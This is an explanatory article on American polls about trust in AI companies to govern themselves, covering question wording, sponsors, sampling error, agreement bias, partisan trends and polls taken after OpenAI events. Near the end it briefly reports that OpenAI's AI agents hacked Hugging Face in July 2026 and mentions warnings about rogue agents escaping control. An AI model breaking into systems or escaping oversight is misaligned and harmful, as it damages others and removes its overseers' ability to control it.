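# Polls on public trust in AI companies to govern themselves

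## What the polls ask and who runs them

Polls on public trust in AI companies ask people whether the companies and their executives will keep the technology safe without being forced to. Most of these polls come from the United States and date from 2023 or later, after ChatGPT had made AI widely discussed. Politicians, journalists and campaigners cite them in debates over whether government should regulate the industry. Some of the pollsters are campaigners themselves, while others are universities, research centres or market-research firms that take no side on AI law.

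### Self-regulation and external regulation

Self-regulation means that AI companies set, apply and check their own safety rules, with no outside body able to compel them. Their safety policies state what dangers they will look for in a new model and what they will do if they find one. Some companies rely on an internal board. The board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 (Chatham House, *The drama at OpenAI*, 2023).

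Companies also make voluntary commitments, which are public promises about safety that carry no legal penalty if broken. The best known are those that leading AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. The polling firm Ipsos told the public that month that the promises included security testing before release, protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and public reports on what each system can do, according to *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a running list of polls kept by the research group AI Impacts. In Ipsos' *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023), Americans split 48% to 42% on whether they trusted the companies to keep these promises.

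External regulation means rules for AI companies that a government or a legally empowered body sets and enforces. It differs from self-regulation in being compulsory, regardless of who tests the models. By June 2026, a US government office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had agreements with several large companies to test their most advanced models. This is still self-regulation, with government help, as long as a company may refuse.

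### Four questions behind one headline

A report that the public "doesn't trust AI companies" can rest on any of four questions.

Some pollsters ask whether the leaders of AI companies are trustworthy. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026), a poll of 13 November, uses its question as its title. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, included a similar question, and 74% of adults said they trusted the leaders "not so much" or not at all. Neither question mentions safety, so respondents may be thinking of jobs, privacy or one executive's politics.

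Other polls ask whether companies will develop AI responsibly. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asks about confidence in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly". Gallup asks a similar question, whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% have "a lot" or "some" trust. But "businesses" includes banks and retailers that use chatbots, so the figure is a poor guide to opinion of the companies that build the models.

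A narrower question is whether the companies can be trusted to regulate themselves. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation, asked respondents whether they agreed with the statement "Tech company executives can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry". AIPI repeated the question in a later poll, *AIPI Survey*, with answers ranging from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", followed by "not sure". Respondents who trust the executives have to disagree with a negative statement to say so.

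The remaining question is about policy. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), from June, offered respondents a choice between company-led and government-led safety standards, with "not sure" as a third option. Under company-led standards, AI companies would "develop and follow their own safety standards" and judge for themselves whether they meet them. Under government-led standards, the federal government would set the standards and judge whether companies meet them. These options closely match the definitions of self-regulation and external regulation given above, except that the government option leaves out what happens to a company that fails.

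A headline that counts distrust of AI companies as support for government rules can misrepresent respondents who distrust both. A respondent might think a technology executive will cut corners when a rival is about to release something better, and so agree that executives can't be trusted to self-regulate. She might also think that Congress doesn't understand software and that the companies would soon control any new agency. Asked to choose between company-led and government-led standards, she could consistently answer "not sure", though she might have picked independent experts or the courts if the survey had offered them.

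Many people distrust AI companies but don't favor government regulation or don't trust it to work. In AIPI's first poll, in July 2023, 82% agreed with a statement expressing distrust of executives, but only 57% preferred government regulation to industry self-regulation, which 18% chose. At least 25% of the sample therefore distrusted the executives and did not choose government regulation. In Pew's February 2026 figures, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively, so at least 26% doubted both.

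Results also depend on which answers a poll offers. Gallup let respondents choose more than one source of rules for AI safety. 54% wanted the US government to write them, 53% wanted companies to develop a shared set together, and 16% would let each company write its own. A question that makes people choose between government rules and shared company rules can't record that someone wants both. Many people also have no view. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 56% said they did not know enough to say whether they trusted the government or the AI company Anthropic more to judge whether a model is safe.

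Press reports of AIPI's first poll blurred these distinctions. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported the 82% in the same sentence as a preference for federal regulation, as though one measured the other. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more 'concerned' than 'excited' about artificial intelligence development* described the same figure as distrust of executives "to make wise decisions with their own creation", which is closer to a question about character.

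### The pollsters and who pays them

Daniel Colson, who had earlier co-founded a financial technology company, launched the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) in August 2023. Its founding announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, said that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion", and that AIPI would fill the gap, use polls to build relationships with lawmakers, and "pressure lawmakers to take action". AIPI now describes itself as an independent research organisation, and Colson runs a separate lobbying non-profit, the AI Policy Network.

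Donors who worry about extreme risks from AI fund the AI Policy Institute's work. Its fundraising appeal lists grants of $1.435 million and $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic grant-maker, along with gifts from individuals. The institute set a base budget of $3.87 million for 2026, with about a quarter for polling, research and events.

Pew is a research centre that takes no position on policy and is funded mainly by a charity, The Pew Charitable Trusts. Quinnipiac University pays for its own poll and ran its 2026 surveys on AI with its business school and its school of computing and engineering. Gallup is a company that does much of its AI polling with partners. It worked with Bentley University on the survey on business, and with the Walton Family Foundation and the investment firm GSV Ventures on research on young adults. Such partners usually pay some or all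 of the cost.

Ipsos and YouGov are market-research firms. They poll for news organisations, as Ipsos does for Reuters and YouGov (2026) does for *The Economist*. They also publish some questions of their own and sell surveys to anyone who wants one. YouGov carried out AIPI's July 2023 poll, for example, as a paid survey. A well-known firm named on a poll therefore collected the answers but may not have chosen the questions.

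AI Impacts labels AIPI a "pro-caution advocacy organization" in its list. An advocacy group can still collect sound data, and AIPI publishes its toplines (the exact wording of each question and the overall percentages), so anyone can check how it asked. But toplines don't show whether a sponsor left other polls unpublished. AI Impacts warns that two other groups, Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities, may decide whether to release a survey based on its results.

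### Samples, weights and margins of error

AIPI now designs and runs its own surveys. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that the June 2026 poll drew 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels, which are pools of people who signed up to take online surveys, supplied by Cint. Pew's American Trends Panel is a probability panel, whose members Pew recruited by random selection, mostly from home addresses. Quinnipiac's computers dial random telephone numbers, and live interviewers talk to whoever answers. Opt-in panels are by far the cheapest and fastest of these methods, which suits an organisation that wants to publish a poll within days of a news story.

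These samples all differ from the population, so pollsters weight the answers. Suppose half of a sample has a college degree, compared with 35% of the public. The pollster counts each graduate as 0.7 of a person and everyone else as 1.3, so that graduates make up 35% of the weighted sample. AIPI weights by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. It also gives less weight to people who fail attention checks, which are questions used to identify people who click without reading.

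Weighting makes a result less precise because it counts some people's answers more than others'. This widens the margin of error, the range around a percentage that allows for chance in who was sampled. For a result near 50% from a simple random sample of n people, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is 0.98 divided by the square root of n.

AI Policy Institute's *New Poll* reports a sample of 1,238 registered voters, surveyed on 29 and 30 November 2023, and a margin of error of ±3.9 points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about ±2.8 points (0.98/√1,238). A margin of ±3.9 points corresponds to a simple random sample of about 630 people ((0.98/0.039)²), so weighting has in effect halved the sample. Pollsters call the ratio of the two sizes, here about 2, the design effect.

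Polls that begin with random selection also have a design effect, though a smaller one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), from a university centre with a probability panel, both include it in their margins of error. The last two columns below are calculated with the formula.

| Poll | People asked | Reported margin | Margin if simple random | Effective sample |
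|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, November 2023 | 1,238 | ±3.9 | ±2.8 | about 630 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | ±4.2 | ±3.1 | about 540 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 1,397 | ±3.3 | ±2.6 | about 880 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 | ±3.48 | ±2.7 | about 790 |

A change between two polls has a larger margin of error than either poll's own result. If one poll has a margin of ±3.9 points and a later one ±4.2, the change has to exceed about 5.7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Results for a single party are also less precise. AIPI's June 2026 sample included about 339 Republicans, and their margin would be about ±7 points with the same design effect.

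Survey researchers disagree about whether an opt-in poll should report a margin of error. The formula assumes a random sample, but members of an opt-in panel chose to join, and nobody can work out how likely any given adult was to do so. Critics conclude that the margin implies unjustified precision. Defenders answer that it is a fair guide if the weighting accounts for the differences between the panel and the public, and that random-dialling polls rely on a similar assumption because most people who are called don't take part. That reply is reasonable, but it depends on a large assumption about the weighting that the margin can't be used to test.

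The assumption could fail on AI use, for example. AIPI does not weight by it, and people who fill in surveys online may well use chatbots more than other people do. In the July 2023 Ipsos poll, AI users were much more likely than the general public to trust the companies. A panel with too many AI users would therefore understate distrust, whereas a critic of AIPI might expect its polls to overstate it. A larger sample from the same panel would have the same bias. AIPI did have YouGov re-run some of its questions in 2023 and reports that the results "tracked closely". This is reassuring about AIPI's supplier, but YouGov's panel is also opt-in and the wording was identical, so the comparison could not detect a fault common to both panels or one in the questions.

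A poll's margin of error doesn't account for the effects of question wording. According to the method note to a May 2026 poll in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026), wording and order can influence results "in addition to sampling error". The effect can be large. AI Impacts points to a 2017 survey in which half the respondents agreed that AI is humanity's greatest existential threat, and to another, a year later, in which people who saw a list of fifteen global risks ranked AI near the bottom. In AIPI's June 2026 poll, 57% chose to ban new data centres from their community when the alternative was centres with no AI rules, but 38% chose the identically worded ban when the alternative came with safety requirements.

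## How much distrust the polls find and how it has changed

In AIPI's first poll, 82% of respondents said they distrusted technology executives. YouGov surveyed 1,001 registered voters between 18 and 21 July 2023, with a margin of error of ±3.3 points, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*.

The share of voters who did trust the executives is less certain. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* gives only the 82% who did not. The Washington Examiner reported that 13% did, which would leave about 5% unsure. That is more plausible than the 18% left after subtracting 82 from 100, which counts every unsure voter as trusting. However, the same article misreports AIPI's figure for voters who want AI development slowed as 82% instead of 72%.

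### Two Ipsos polls, five weeks apart

Ipsos published two seemingly contradictory results a day apart in July 2023. On 26 July it reported that Americans were split 48% to 42% over trusting AI companies. The next day, Ipsos' *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* (2023) put distrust at 83% and trust at 15%. Ipsos had conducted this second poll first, in June.

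| | June poll | July poll |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 16–18 June 2023 | 24 July 2023 |
| Sample | 1,023 adults, probability panel | 1,000 adults, opt-in sources |
| Other topics | Trust in government, responsibility for AI's problems, AI use | The White House commitments, AI's effect on society, AI use |
| Object of trust | Companies developing AI, to do so responsibly | Tech companies, to uphold their commitment to developing AI responsibly |
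| Answers as reported | Trust or do not trust | Agree or disagree that they trust |
| Trusting | 15% | 48% |
| Distrusting | 83% | 42% |
| Neither | 2% | 10% |

The two trust figures are 33 points apart, which is too large a gap for chance to explain. Ipsos gives a margin of error of ±3.4 points for the June poll. For July it gives a "credibility interval" of ±5.3 points after weighting, because it holds that ordinary margins of error do not apply to opt-in samples. Taking both at face value, a difference of more than about 6 points would be hard to attribute to sampling.

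Ipsos weighted its opt-in July sample for recent chatbot use, with its own probability panel as the benchmark, to avoid overrepresenting AI enthusiasts. About 15% of the weighted sample had used an AI chat program in the past month, and 67% of AI users trusted the companies. That implies trust of about 45% among everyone else, still three times the June figure. Heavy AI use therefore doesn't explain the result, though the sample may have been unusual in other ways.

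News of the companies' White House commitments, made between the two polls, might explain some of the gap between June's 15% trust and the 48% that Ipsos recorded in July, but probably not all of it. Only 32% of the July sample had heard about the commitments. If all of those people trusted the companies, and everyone else did so at June's rate, total trust would be only 42%.

The questionnaire may have affected the answers more than the news did. Ipsos asked the July respondents about specific promises, and 77% supported a commitment to security testing. If the trust question followed that list, respondents had just been thinking about companies behaving well.

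They were also judging something narrower. A person can expect a company to carry out a security test that it promised at the White House and still doubt that it will develop AI responsibly, perhaps because the promised test is too weak. Ipsos blurred this distinction in its July summary, which described Americans as split over trusting companies "to develop AI responsibly", which is almost exactly what the June poll measured.

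The two polls differed in so many ways that nobody can say how many of the 33 points each difference contributed. To measure the effect of one difference, such as the list of commitments, Ipsos would have had to split a single sample at random and vary only that part of the questionnaire between the halves. The June result is the better guide to general trust because it comes from a probability panel and concerns the companies' conduct as a whole. The July result is better read as opinion about one set of promises.

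### Agreement bias

The July item was an agree-disagree question, in which respondents hear one statement and say whether they agree. Some people agree with whatever statement they hear, perhaps to be polite or because they have no firm view and find it easier to agree than to think of an objection. Survey researchers call this agreement bias, or acquiescence. It inflates measured trust when the statement favours the companies and measured distrust when the statement is hostile to them.

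On 3 May 2024 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) again asked people whether executives "can't be trusted to self-regulate the AI industry", a statement worded against the companies. Of the 1,053 respondents, 73% agreed, half of them strongly, while 14% disagreed and 12% were not sure. In July 2023, when Ipsos used a statement worded in the companies' favour, only 42% gave the distrustful answer.

Agreement bias could produce both results if about a third of people agreed with whatever statement they heard. This estimate assumes that the two samples held identical views and differed only in the statement they heard. People who agree with everything would then count as distrustful in AIPI's poll and trusting in Ipsos', and only people with a real opinion would disagree with either statement. Real distrust would therefore be 42% (those who disagreed with Ipsos' statement) and real trust 14% (those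 who disagreed with AIPI's). Subtracting these from the shares who agreed with each statement gives the share who agree with everything, which would be 73 − 42 = 31% in AIPI's poll and 48 − 14 = 34% in Ipsos'.

That is probably too many. In the same May survey, AIPI asked people whether they agreed that it didn't matter to them if something they read or watched came from AI. Only 24% agreed and 66% disagreed, so at most 24% of the sample can have agreed with every statement. This limit isn't strict, because people may agree more readily with a statement about corporate self-regulation, which they have seldom considered, than with one about their own reading. Still, it suggests that agreement bias explains only some of the gap between the two polls. Subtracting the full 24 points from AIPI's 73% leaves 49% who distrust the executives, compared with 14% who trust them.

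Asking people to choose between options avoids their tendency to agree with statements, but it can force undecided people to pick a side. In AIPI's May survey, 50% agreed that it would be good to stop AI progress or slow it significantly, and 17% weren't sure. Later in the same survey, AIPI offered only "faster" and "slower", and 83% chose slower. Some of the increase is because "slower" is a milder demand, and some is because undecided people had no third option.

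A balanced question that lets respondents choose neither answer avoids both problems. In November 2025 the progressive campaign group Demand Progress asked 2,257 likely voters whether they "trust or distrust the technology companies developing AI systems to adequately prioritize safety". Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports that 12% trusted the companies, 70% distrusted them and 19% chose neither. The sponsor wanted a case for regulation and the sample came from web panels, but the wording doesn't push respondents either way, so high distrust does not depend on asking people about a hostile statement.

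Pew's question about confidence in AI companies is also neutral and gives a lower figure. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) found in February 2026 that 8% had a great deal or quite a bit of confidence, 25% had some, 38% had not too much and 21% had none. The 59% that Pew reports as lacking confidence combines the last two groups. It excludes people with "some" confidence, who might well answer "distrust" if they had to choose between "trust" and "distrust".

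### Distrust in late 2026

Recent polls still find low confidence in the industry and its leaders. In a Pew survey of November 2026, 33% of adults had confidence in technology leaders to act in the public's best interests. *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that this was lower than for any other group Pew asked about. In Pew's February survey, 33% also had at least some confidence in companies on AI, but the matching figures don't mean that opinion was unchanged, because the November question was about leaders and their conduct in general.

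University of Southern California researchers found much stronger distrust in October, when they surveyed 2,980 adults about data centres. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that 71% did not trust big technology companies "at all" to do what is best for society in developing data centres, and 59% said the same of the national government. The 71% includes only people who gave the most negative answer. In Pew's February survey, just 21% had no confidence at all in companies to develop AI responsibly.

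The subject of the questions probably explains much of that difference. A data centre can raise electricity bills or take over land near someone's home, and "big tech" may make people think of social media companies as much as AI laboratories. The USC result is good evidence of hostility to data centre developers, but weaker evidence about whether people trust AI companies to test their models.

Polls about named executives are similarly hard to interpret. In August 2026 CNBC asked more than 1,000 adults aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that most said "don't trust" about each of nine executives, including 69% for OpenAI's Sam Altman and 81% for Alex Karp of the data-analysis company Palantir. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, at 35%. Some respondents may have chosen "don't trust" only because they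 had never heard of an executive, and others because of his politics. The same ambiguity affects Quinnipiac's September poll, in which 74% of adults had little or no trust in AI leaders.

GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys from several countries, describes trust in technology companies and governments to manage AI as "low to middling". That description fits the results from Pew's graded scale better than those from polls with only two answers, but among the American questions discussed here, only Ipsos' item on the commitments showed more trust than distrust.

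### Questions repeated in the same words

These figures cannot be read as a trend. In date order, trust would go from 15% in June 2023 to 48% in July 2023, 12% in November 2025 and 33% in November 2026, but most of that movement would come from differences in the questions. A single poll cannot show a trend either, although Axios presented AIPI's July 2023 result as an example of "slowly eroding trust in tech companies". To measure change, a pollster has to ask similar samples the same question at least twice.

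On AIPI's own repeated question, by contrast, agreement that executives can't be trusted fell from 82% in July 2023 to 73% in May 2024. That drop is larger than the roughly 6 points that the combined margins of error would allow by chance. But YouGov supplied the 2023 sample, and AIPI used other web panels in 2024. If the Washington Examiner's figure of 13% for the trusting share in 2023 is right, that share barely moved, and most of the change was a rise in unsure answers from about 5% to 12%. The drop is therefore only weak evidence that trust improved.

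Pew and Gallup offer firmer comparisons, since both used probability panels throughout.

| Share with little or no trust or confidence | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: US companies, to develop and use AI responsibly | – | 59% | – | 59% |
| Pew Research Center: US government, to regulate AI effectively | – | 62% | – | 67% |
| Gallup with Bentley University: businesses, to use AI responsibly | 79% | 77% | 69% | 73% |

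Pew's figure for companies was the same in August 2024 and February 2026. The detailed answers hardly changed either, with the share who had no confidence at all going from 20% to 21%. Confidence in the companies did not rise with chatbot use, which grew from a third of adults to about half over the same period, even though AI users were more trusting than non-users in Ipsos' July 2023 poll.

Gallup's question with Bentley University covers all firms that use AI and not just the developers, but it has the advantage of four annual readings. Tech.co reported the 79% for 2023, from a survey of 5,458 adults. In Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 44% trusted businesses "not much" and 33% "not at all", which makes 77%. Trust then rose to 31% in 2025, ten points above its 2023 level according to Bentley-Gallup (2025), and slipped to 27% in 2026. (The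 table's last two Gallup figures are what remains after subtracting these shares from 100.)

In the annual readings, trust in businesses rose in 2025 and then fell. Confidence in AI companies may have done the same without changing Pew's flat results, because Pew did not repeat its question in 2025.

General opinion of AI has worsened faster than trust in the businesses using it has fallen. The share of adults who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024, then rose to 39% by 2026. Distrust of businesses was still six points below its 2023 level.

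### Diverging parties and younger adults

Pew's total did not change because distrust fell among Republicans and rose by a similar amount among Democrats, and the parties are similar in size. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the share with little or no confidence in AI companies fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats, counting people who lean towards each party.

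Other polls fit this pattern. Their overall levels aren't comparable, but Republicans and Democrats within each poll answered the same question, so the gap between the parties is more informative.

| Poll | Republicans distrusting | Democrats distrusting |
|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, June 2023 | 86% | 81% |
| AI Policy Institute, May 2024 | 80% | 72% |
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| Demand Progress, November 2025 | 58% | 78% |
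| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 53% | 65% |

In 2023 and 2024, Republicans were as distrustful of AI companies as Democrats or slightly more so, by margins that could be due to chance. By late 2025, Democrats were clearly more distrustful. The presidency had changed parties in between, and opinion of the government shifted in the same direction by a larger amount. The share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Some people may be judging AI companies partly by the administration they associate them with. If so, another change of president could shift the figures again even if the companies behave the same.

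The best evidence of growing distrust comes from adults under 30. Gallup found that their trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Republicans' trust also fell on Gallup's question, from 41% to 35%, though they remained the most trusting party. This seems to conflict with Pew's finding that Republicans gained confidence in AI companies, but Pew compared 2024 with 2026, so its results would not show a peak in between.

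Distrust has not kept growing among the public as a whole. Trust in businesses improved for two years before it fell, and confidence in AI companies was no lower in early 2026 than in the summer of 2024. The polls better support a narrower claim, that distrust of AI companies has grown among Democrats since 2024 and distrust of businesses using AI grew sharply among young adults in the year to 2026. The finding on young adults rests on a single year's change, so Gallup's next annual survey will be the first test of whether it lasts.

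## What polls taken after events can show

Asking the same question repeatedly can show that opinion has changed, but seldom why. For example, Gallup found that trust in businesses fell from 31% to 27% between two surveys, but a whole year of news separated them. Event polls seem to offer an explanation, because pollsters run them soon after a news event and ask how it affects people's views. AIPI ran two about OpenAI, in November 2023 and May 2024, and presented both as evidence that voters wanted regulation.

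### The OpenAI board crisis

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI's business and had a duty to put the company's mission of safe AI that benefits everyone ahead of profit. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered them jobs. Within five days Altman had returned and most of the directors who dismissed him had left the board.

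Many people saw the crisis as a test of self-regulation. The board was the only body inside OpenAI that could overrule its chief executive, and its decision to dismiss Altman was reversed. The episode is good evidence that staff and investors could overturn the board's decision, which would matter in a future dispute about safety. But it does not show that OpenAI had broken a safety rule, because the directors never said that they had dismissed Altman over a safety problem.

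The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) ran its November poll about a week after Altman's return. According to its press release, *Americans Believe Sam Altman Saga Underscores Need for Government Regulations*, 59% thought the turmoil increased the need for government regulation of AI, 13% thought it reduced the need, and 28% gave some other answer. The release paraphrases the question and calls the events "leadership chaos". If the question used those words, the wording itself would have nudged people towards regulation.

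Daniel Colson, AIPI's director, concluded that the saga had made it clear to Americans that "we cannot rely on private industry to govern AI", and he called for "aggressive" government action. The poll offers some evidence that most voters saw a need for regulation. It doesn't show that the crisis persuaded them, and the 59% may include people who wanted only modest rules.

### The end of OpenAI's long-term safety team

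AIPI ran its second poll on 18 May 2024, after a week in which OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, and disbanded the team that worked on the long-term risks of AI. The poll included 1,089 registered voters and had a margin of error of ±5.2 points, the same as a simple random sample of about 355 people.

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) gave respondents a good deal of information in the survey reported in *Americans Concerned About ChatGPT-4o Launch, Support Federal Legislation*. It showed them videos of OpenAI's demonstrations, after which 57% said they were worried and 24% excited. It also told them that many safety researchers had left OpenAI, and that Jan Leike, the departing head of the safety team, had complained that the company denied the team the resources it needed and put new products first.

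Again 59% said the developments strengthened the case for regulating AI companies. The news made 47% view OpenAI less favourably and 9% view it more favourably, by their own account, while 44% said it made no difference. At least 12% of the sample therefore thought the news strengthened the case for regulation without thinking any less of OpenAI. Some of them may already have had a low opinion of the company.

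On a separate question about who should be responsible for safety testing, 77% wanted the government to require it for powerful models instead of leaving it to the companies. Because this question was about policy, people could answer it without knowing how the news had affected them. But AIPI had just told them about a company that seemed to neglect safety, so the 77% may be higher than it would have been in a survey that didn't mention OpenAI. The release includes no earlier result for comparison.

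### Asking people whether they changed their minds

Questions about the effect of an event assume that people can compare their present opinion with an earlier one. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, found that people who are asked how some news changed their attitude often report the attitude itself instead. Graham and Coppock call this response substitution, because people answer an easier question than the one they were asked.

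Suppose a voter wanted AI regulation equally strongly before and after the OpenAI crisis. The accurate answer is that the crisis made no difference, but that can sound like indifference to regulation, so she says that the crisis increased the need for it. A voter who has always opposed regulation says that it reduced the need, for the same reason. If everyone answered like this, the poll would find a large majority for "increased" even though the crisis had changed nobody's mind.

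AIPI's results look much like that. In its first poll, in July 2023, four months before the crisis, 57% of voters preferred government regulation and 18% preferred industry self-regulation. The split over the board crisis was 59% to 13%, and the "increases" figure was 59% again in May 2024, after a quite different event. The questions differ, so the similarity may be partly coincidence, but these are roughly the figures to expect if most people were restating a view they already held.

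One result in the May poll, however, suggests that people were not only restating their support for regulation. Democrats were the most likely to support mandatory testing, at 82%, compared with 79% of Republicans and 71% of independents. If people had only been restating their support, Democrats should also have been the most likely to say the events strengthened the case for regulation. But 61% of Republicans and 64% of independents said this, both above the overall 59%, so Democrats must have been below it. The groups are too small for this to be strong evidence.

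Response substitution can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. Loyal supporters of a politician may say that a scandal makes them more likely to vote for him, when they mean they will vote for him despite it. *Errata*, a note correcting four mistakes in Graham and Coppock's article, confirms that direct questions about change get the direction wrong far more often than the alternative the article proposes. None of the corrections changes the article's conclusions.

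Pollsters can instead ask people what their attitude is now and what it would have been if they had never heard the news. The difference between the two answers is the estimated effect of the news. The voter who wanted regulation all along can give the same answer to both questions, and the pollster correctly records no change.

The survey company SurveyMonkey compared the two methods by asking whether a new variant of the COVID virus had affected people's concern about the disease. SurveyMonkey's *How to ask about attitude change* gives these results:

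| Effect on concern about COVID | Asked directly about change | Asked the two questions |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 39% | 17% |
| No effect | 43% | 73% |
| Less concerned | 16% | 8% |

The direct question suggests a net rise in concern of 23 points, and the pair of questions suggests 9. SurveyMonkey reports a similar reduction in a test on political attitudes with researchers from Temple and Yale universities. The smaller estimate isn't necessarily more accurate, since people may be poor at imagining what they would have thought. Comparing the methods' accuracy requires an independent measure of the effect, such as an experiment that tells a random half of a sample the news and compares the two halves' answers. AIPI could have run one in May 2024 by telling only half of its respondents about the safety team before asking everyone about mandatory testing.

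AIPI's main question was whether events increased the need or the case for regulation, not whether they had made the respondent more supportive of it. Someone who had long supported regulation could agree that OpenAI's troubles strengthened the case, so the 59% result need not reflect any change of mind. But respondents would be just as tempted to restate an existing view. The distinction also doesn't apply to AIPI's question about viewing OpenAI more or less favourably, which was directly about change.

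### Telling people about the event

Some respondents also first learn of an event from the poll about it. A voter who had never heard of OpenAI's safety team learned from AIPI's poll that the team had existed, that OpenAI had disbanded it and that its head blamed the company. Her answer was a reaction to that description, so it is weak evidence of how the news had affected the wider public, many of whom would not have come across it.

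The effect is clearest in AIPI's comparison of companies. After the videos and the news about the safety team, 52% of respondents had an unfavourable opinion of OpenAI, whereas 54% had a favourable opinion of Microsoft and 61% of Google. The release compares these figures, but AIPI had given respondents bad news only about OpenAI. Similarly, in the November poll, 65% had an unfavourable view of "effective accelerationists", people who want to speed up AI as much as possible, after AIPI explained what they believe. Most voters probably had no view of them before that.

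The opinion of people who have just heard about an event may be more useful to a campaign than that of people who missed it, because campaigners plan to tell voters about such events and need to know how voters will judge them. A legislator might want the same information before opposing a bill that such an event has made prominent.

That defence works best when the survey describes the event as voters would hear it in a real debate, including OpenAI's reply. AIPI came closer to this in another May question, which gave arguments on both sides before asking whether OpenAI should focus more on developing products or on safety, and 67% chose safety. That result is a better guide to how a public debate might go than reactions to Leike's complaint alone.

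### The same question before and after

Asking the same question before and after an event measures change more reliably, because nobody has to remember or imagine an earlier opinion. Agreement with AIPI's statement that executives can't be trusted to self-regulate fell from 82% in July 2023 to 73% on 3 May 2024. Even allowing for the change of survey panel, the fall is some reason to doubt that the board crisis caused a large and lasting rise in distrust. If AIPI had repeated the statement on 18 May, it would have had results from just before and just after the news about the safety team.

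Quinnipiac's two polls of 2026 come closer to this design. For the second, Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September, after months of alarming news about AI. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) mentions a series of security breaches, including one in July in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had also promised to slow work on the most advanced models. Quinnipiac's release on the poll refers to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents".

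The table shows the results related to trust, regulation and harm, including an earlier survey's results from the trend tables of the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). A dash means the published results give no figure.

| Share of adults | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| People leading AI development do not represent their interests | 37% | 47% | – |
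| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% | – |
| Would oppose an AI data centre in their community | – | 65% | 72% |
| Little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies | – | – | 74% |
| Support requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards | – | – | 86% |

In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders, including 45% who had none, and that 86% supported independent standards even if they slowed development. These are the two figures most relevant to self-regulation, but neither has an earlier reading because the poll did not ask either question in March. In March, it reported that "trust in AI remains low", based on a similar figure of 76%, but that question was about trusting information that AI generates, so the 76% and 74% do not show a trend.

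The closest question in March was whether the people or organisations leading AI development represent the respondent's interests. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 5% said they do, 47% said they don't, and 46% said they didn't know enough to say. The share saying they don't had risen by 10 points in a year, mostly because fewer people said they didn't know enough. Suspicion of the industry's leaders was therefore growing well before September's warnings.

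Expectations of harm followed the same pattern, rising 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55%, and then slipping to 53% in the second 2026 poll. The margin of error for the change between the two 2026 polls is about 4.8 points, so the fall could be chance, and any real rise was probably smaller than 3 points. If a poll in late September had asked people whether the warnings made them more worried, a majority might well have said yes, because so many were already worried.

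But the question about harm concerns people's day-to-day lives, while the warnings were about AI systems escaping control. Someone could become much more afraid of a catastrophe, or less trusting of AI companies, and still expect a chatbot to be useful at work. The steady figure is evidence that the warnings did not worsen people's general expectations of AI, but whether they reduced trust in AI leaders is unknown.

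Opposition to local data centres did rise by 7 points, more than chance would easily explain. But the warnings may not have caused the rise, because electricity prices had also gone up and candidates in both parties were campaigning against AI expansion before the midterm elections. The polls were six months apart, which is a long gap, and longer gaps leave room for more such explanations.

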